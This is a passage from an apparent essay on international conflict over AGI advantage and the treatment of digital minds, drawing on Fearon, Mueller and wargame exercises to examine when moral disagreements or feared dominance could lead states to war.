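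A government with deeply held values might therefore get its way against a stronger rival, but the outcome also depends on how much the rival cares. If the strict state demanded that its rival free every digital mind, and the rival's economy and army depended on those minds, the rival's rulers would risk losing power by agreeing. To prevail, the strict state would have to care more about foreign software than they cared about staying in power. It would have a better chance with a limited demand, such as closing a few data centres in a third country.

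Strong conviction on both sides is the most dangerous combination, because the two states can escalate very far before either backs down. Each government might also try to prove its conviction by instructing its AI to launch nuclear weapons automatically if the rival crossed a line, after which it could no longer back down. But a nuclear war over digital minds would probably destroy many of the data centres that held them, which should make a government that wanted to save them more cautious.

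### Wars over an advantage that doesn't exist

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments may still fight because they believe otherwise. Karl Mueller makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that peace depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to become invincible would have the same reason to attack as one that was right. Mueller compares such a government to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

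A series of policy exercises modestly supports this. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants worked through a scenario about the arrival of AGI and recommended what the US government should do. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, quick enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't face the consequences of a war, so real leaders might be more careful.

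Mueller doubts that war is likely, because deterrence usually works and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. China might also prefer to let the United States do the expensive research and then copy it. He worries more about small attacks that a government thinks it can hide, such as hacking or assassination, because the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to remain unknown.

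He recommends that a leading country avoid exaggerating how much AGI will increase its power. That may be difficult, because AI companies attract investment by predicting dramatic changes. A state could also make its data centres harder to disable. This would not threaten a rival and would give it less reason to attack them. But a rival that relied on sabotage to prevent another state's dominance, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, might find this alarming.

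### When values would be the cause

Two states with identical moral views could still fight because each feared the other's growing power. One test of whether values caused a war is whether it would still have happened if both governments had agreed on the disputed question and nothing else had changed.

Values would be the main cause of a war only under fairly demanding conditions. At least one government would have to believe that its rule applied to everyone, and remain dissatisfied even if it were perfectly safe, so that a believable promise never to attack it would not prevent the war. It would also need a reason not to wait, such as victims dying every day or a rival about to make its own answer permanent. Finally, it would have to think that force could succeed with losses it was willing to accept, and that every available bargain was worse than fighting, perhaps because its people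 regarded any compromise as a betrayal.

These conditions are easiest to meet against a weak country. Britain used force against Brazil over the slave trade but backed down in its dispute with the United States over the same issue. A state with a large lead in AI might similarly coerce a small country that mistreated digital minds, and moral conviction could be its real motive.

Between nuclear powers, a disagreement over values would more often lead to war in combination with fear of a rival's dominance. The strict state might tolerate being overtaken by a country that shared its views, and it might tolerate the permissive state's views if the two countries remained equally strong. It would be most tempted to fight when a rival with the opposite answer seemed about to become unstoppable. Ending either the disagreement or the prospect of dominance could then prevent the war.

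To reassure its rival, a leading state would have to address both the rival's fear for its own safety and its moral objections to the leader's plans. The leader could let inspectors confirm that it was not preparing an attack, and promise to leave the rival's territory alone. That might be enough if the rival mainly feared for its own people. If the rival believed that the leader was about to create trillions of enslaved minds in space, it would also want a say in how the leader treated those minds.
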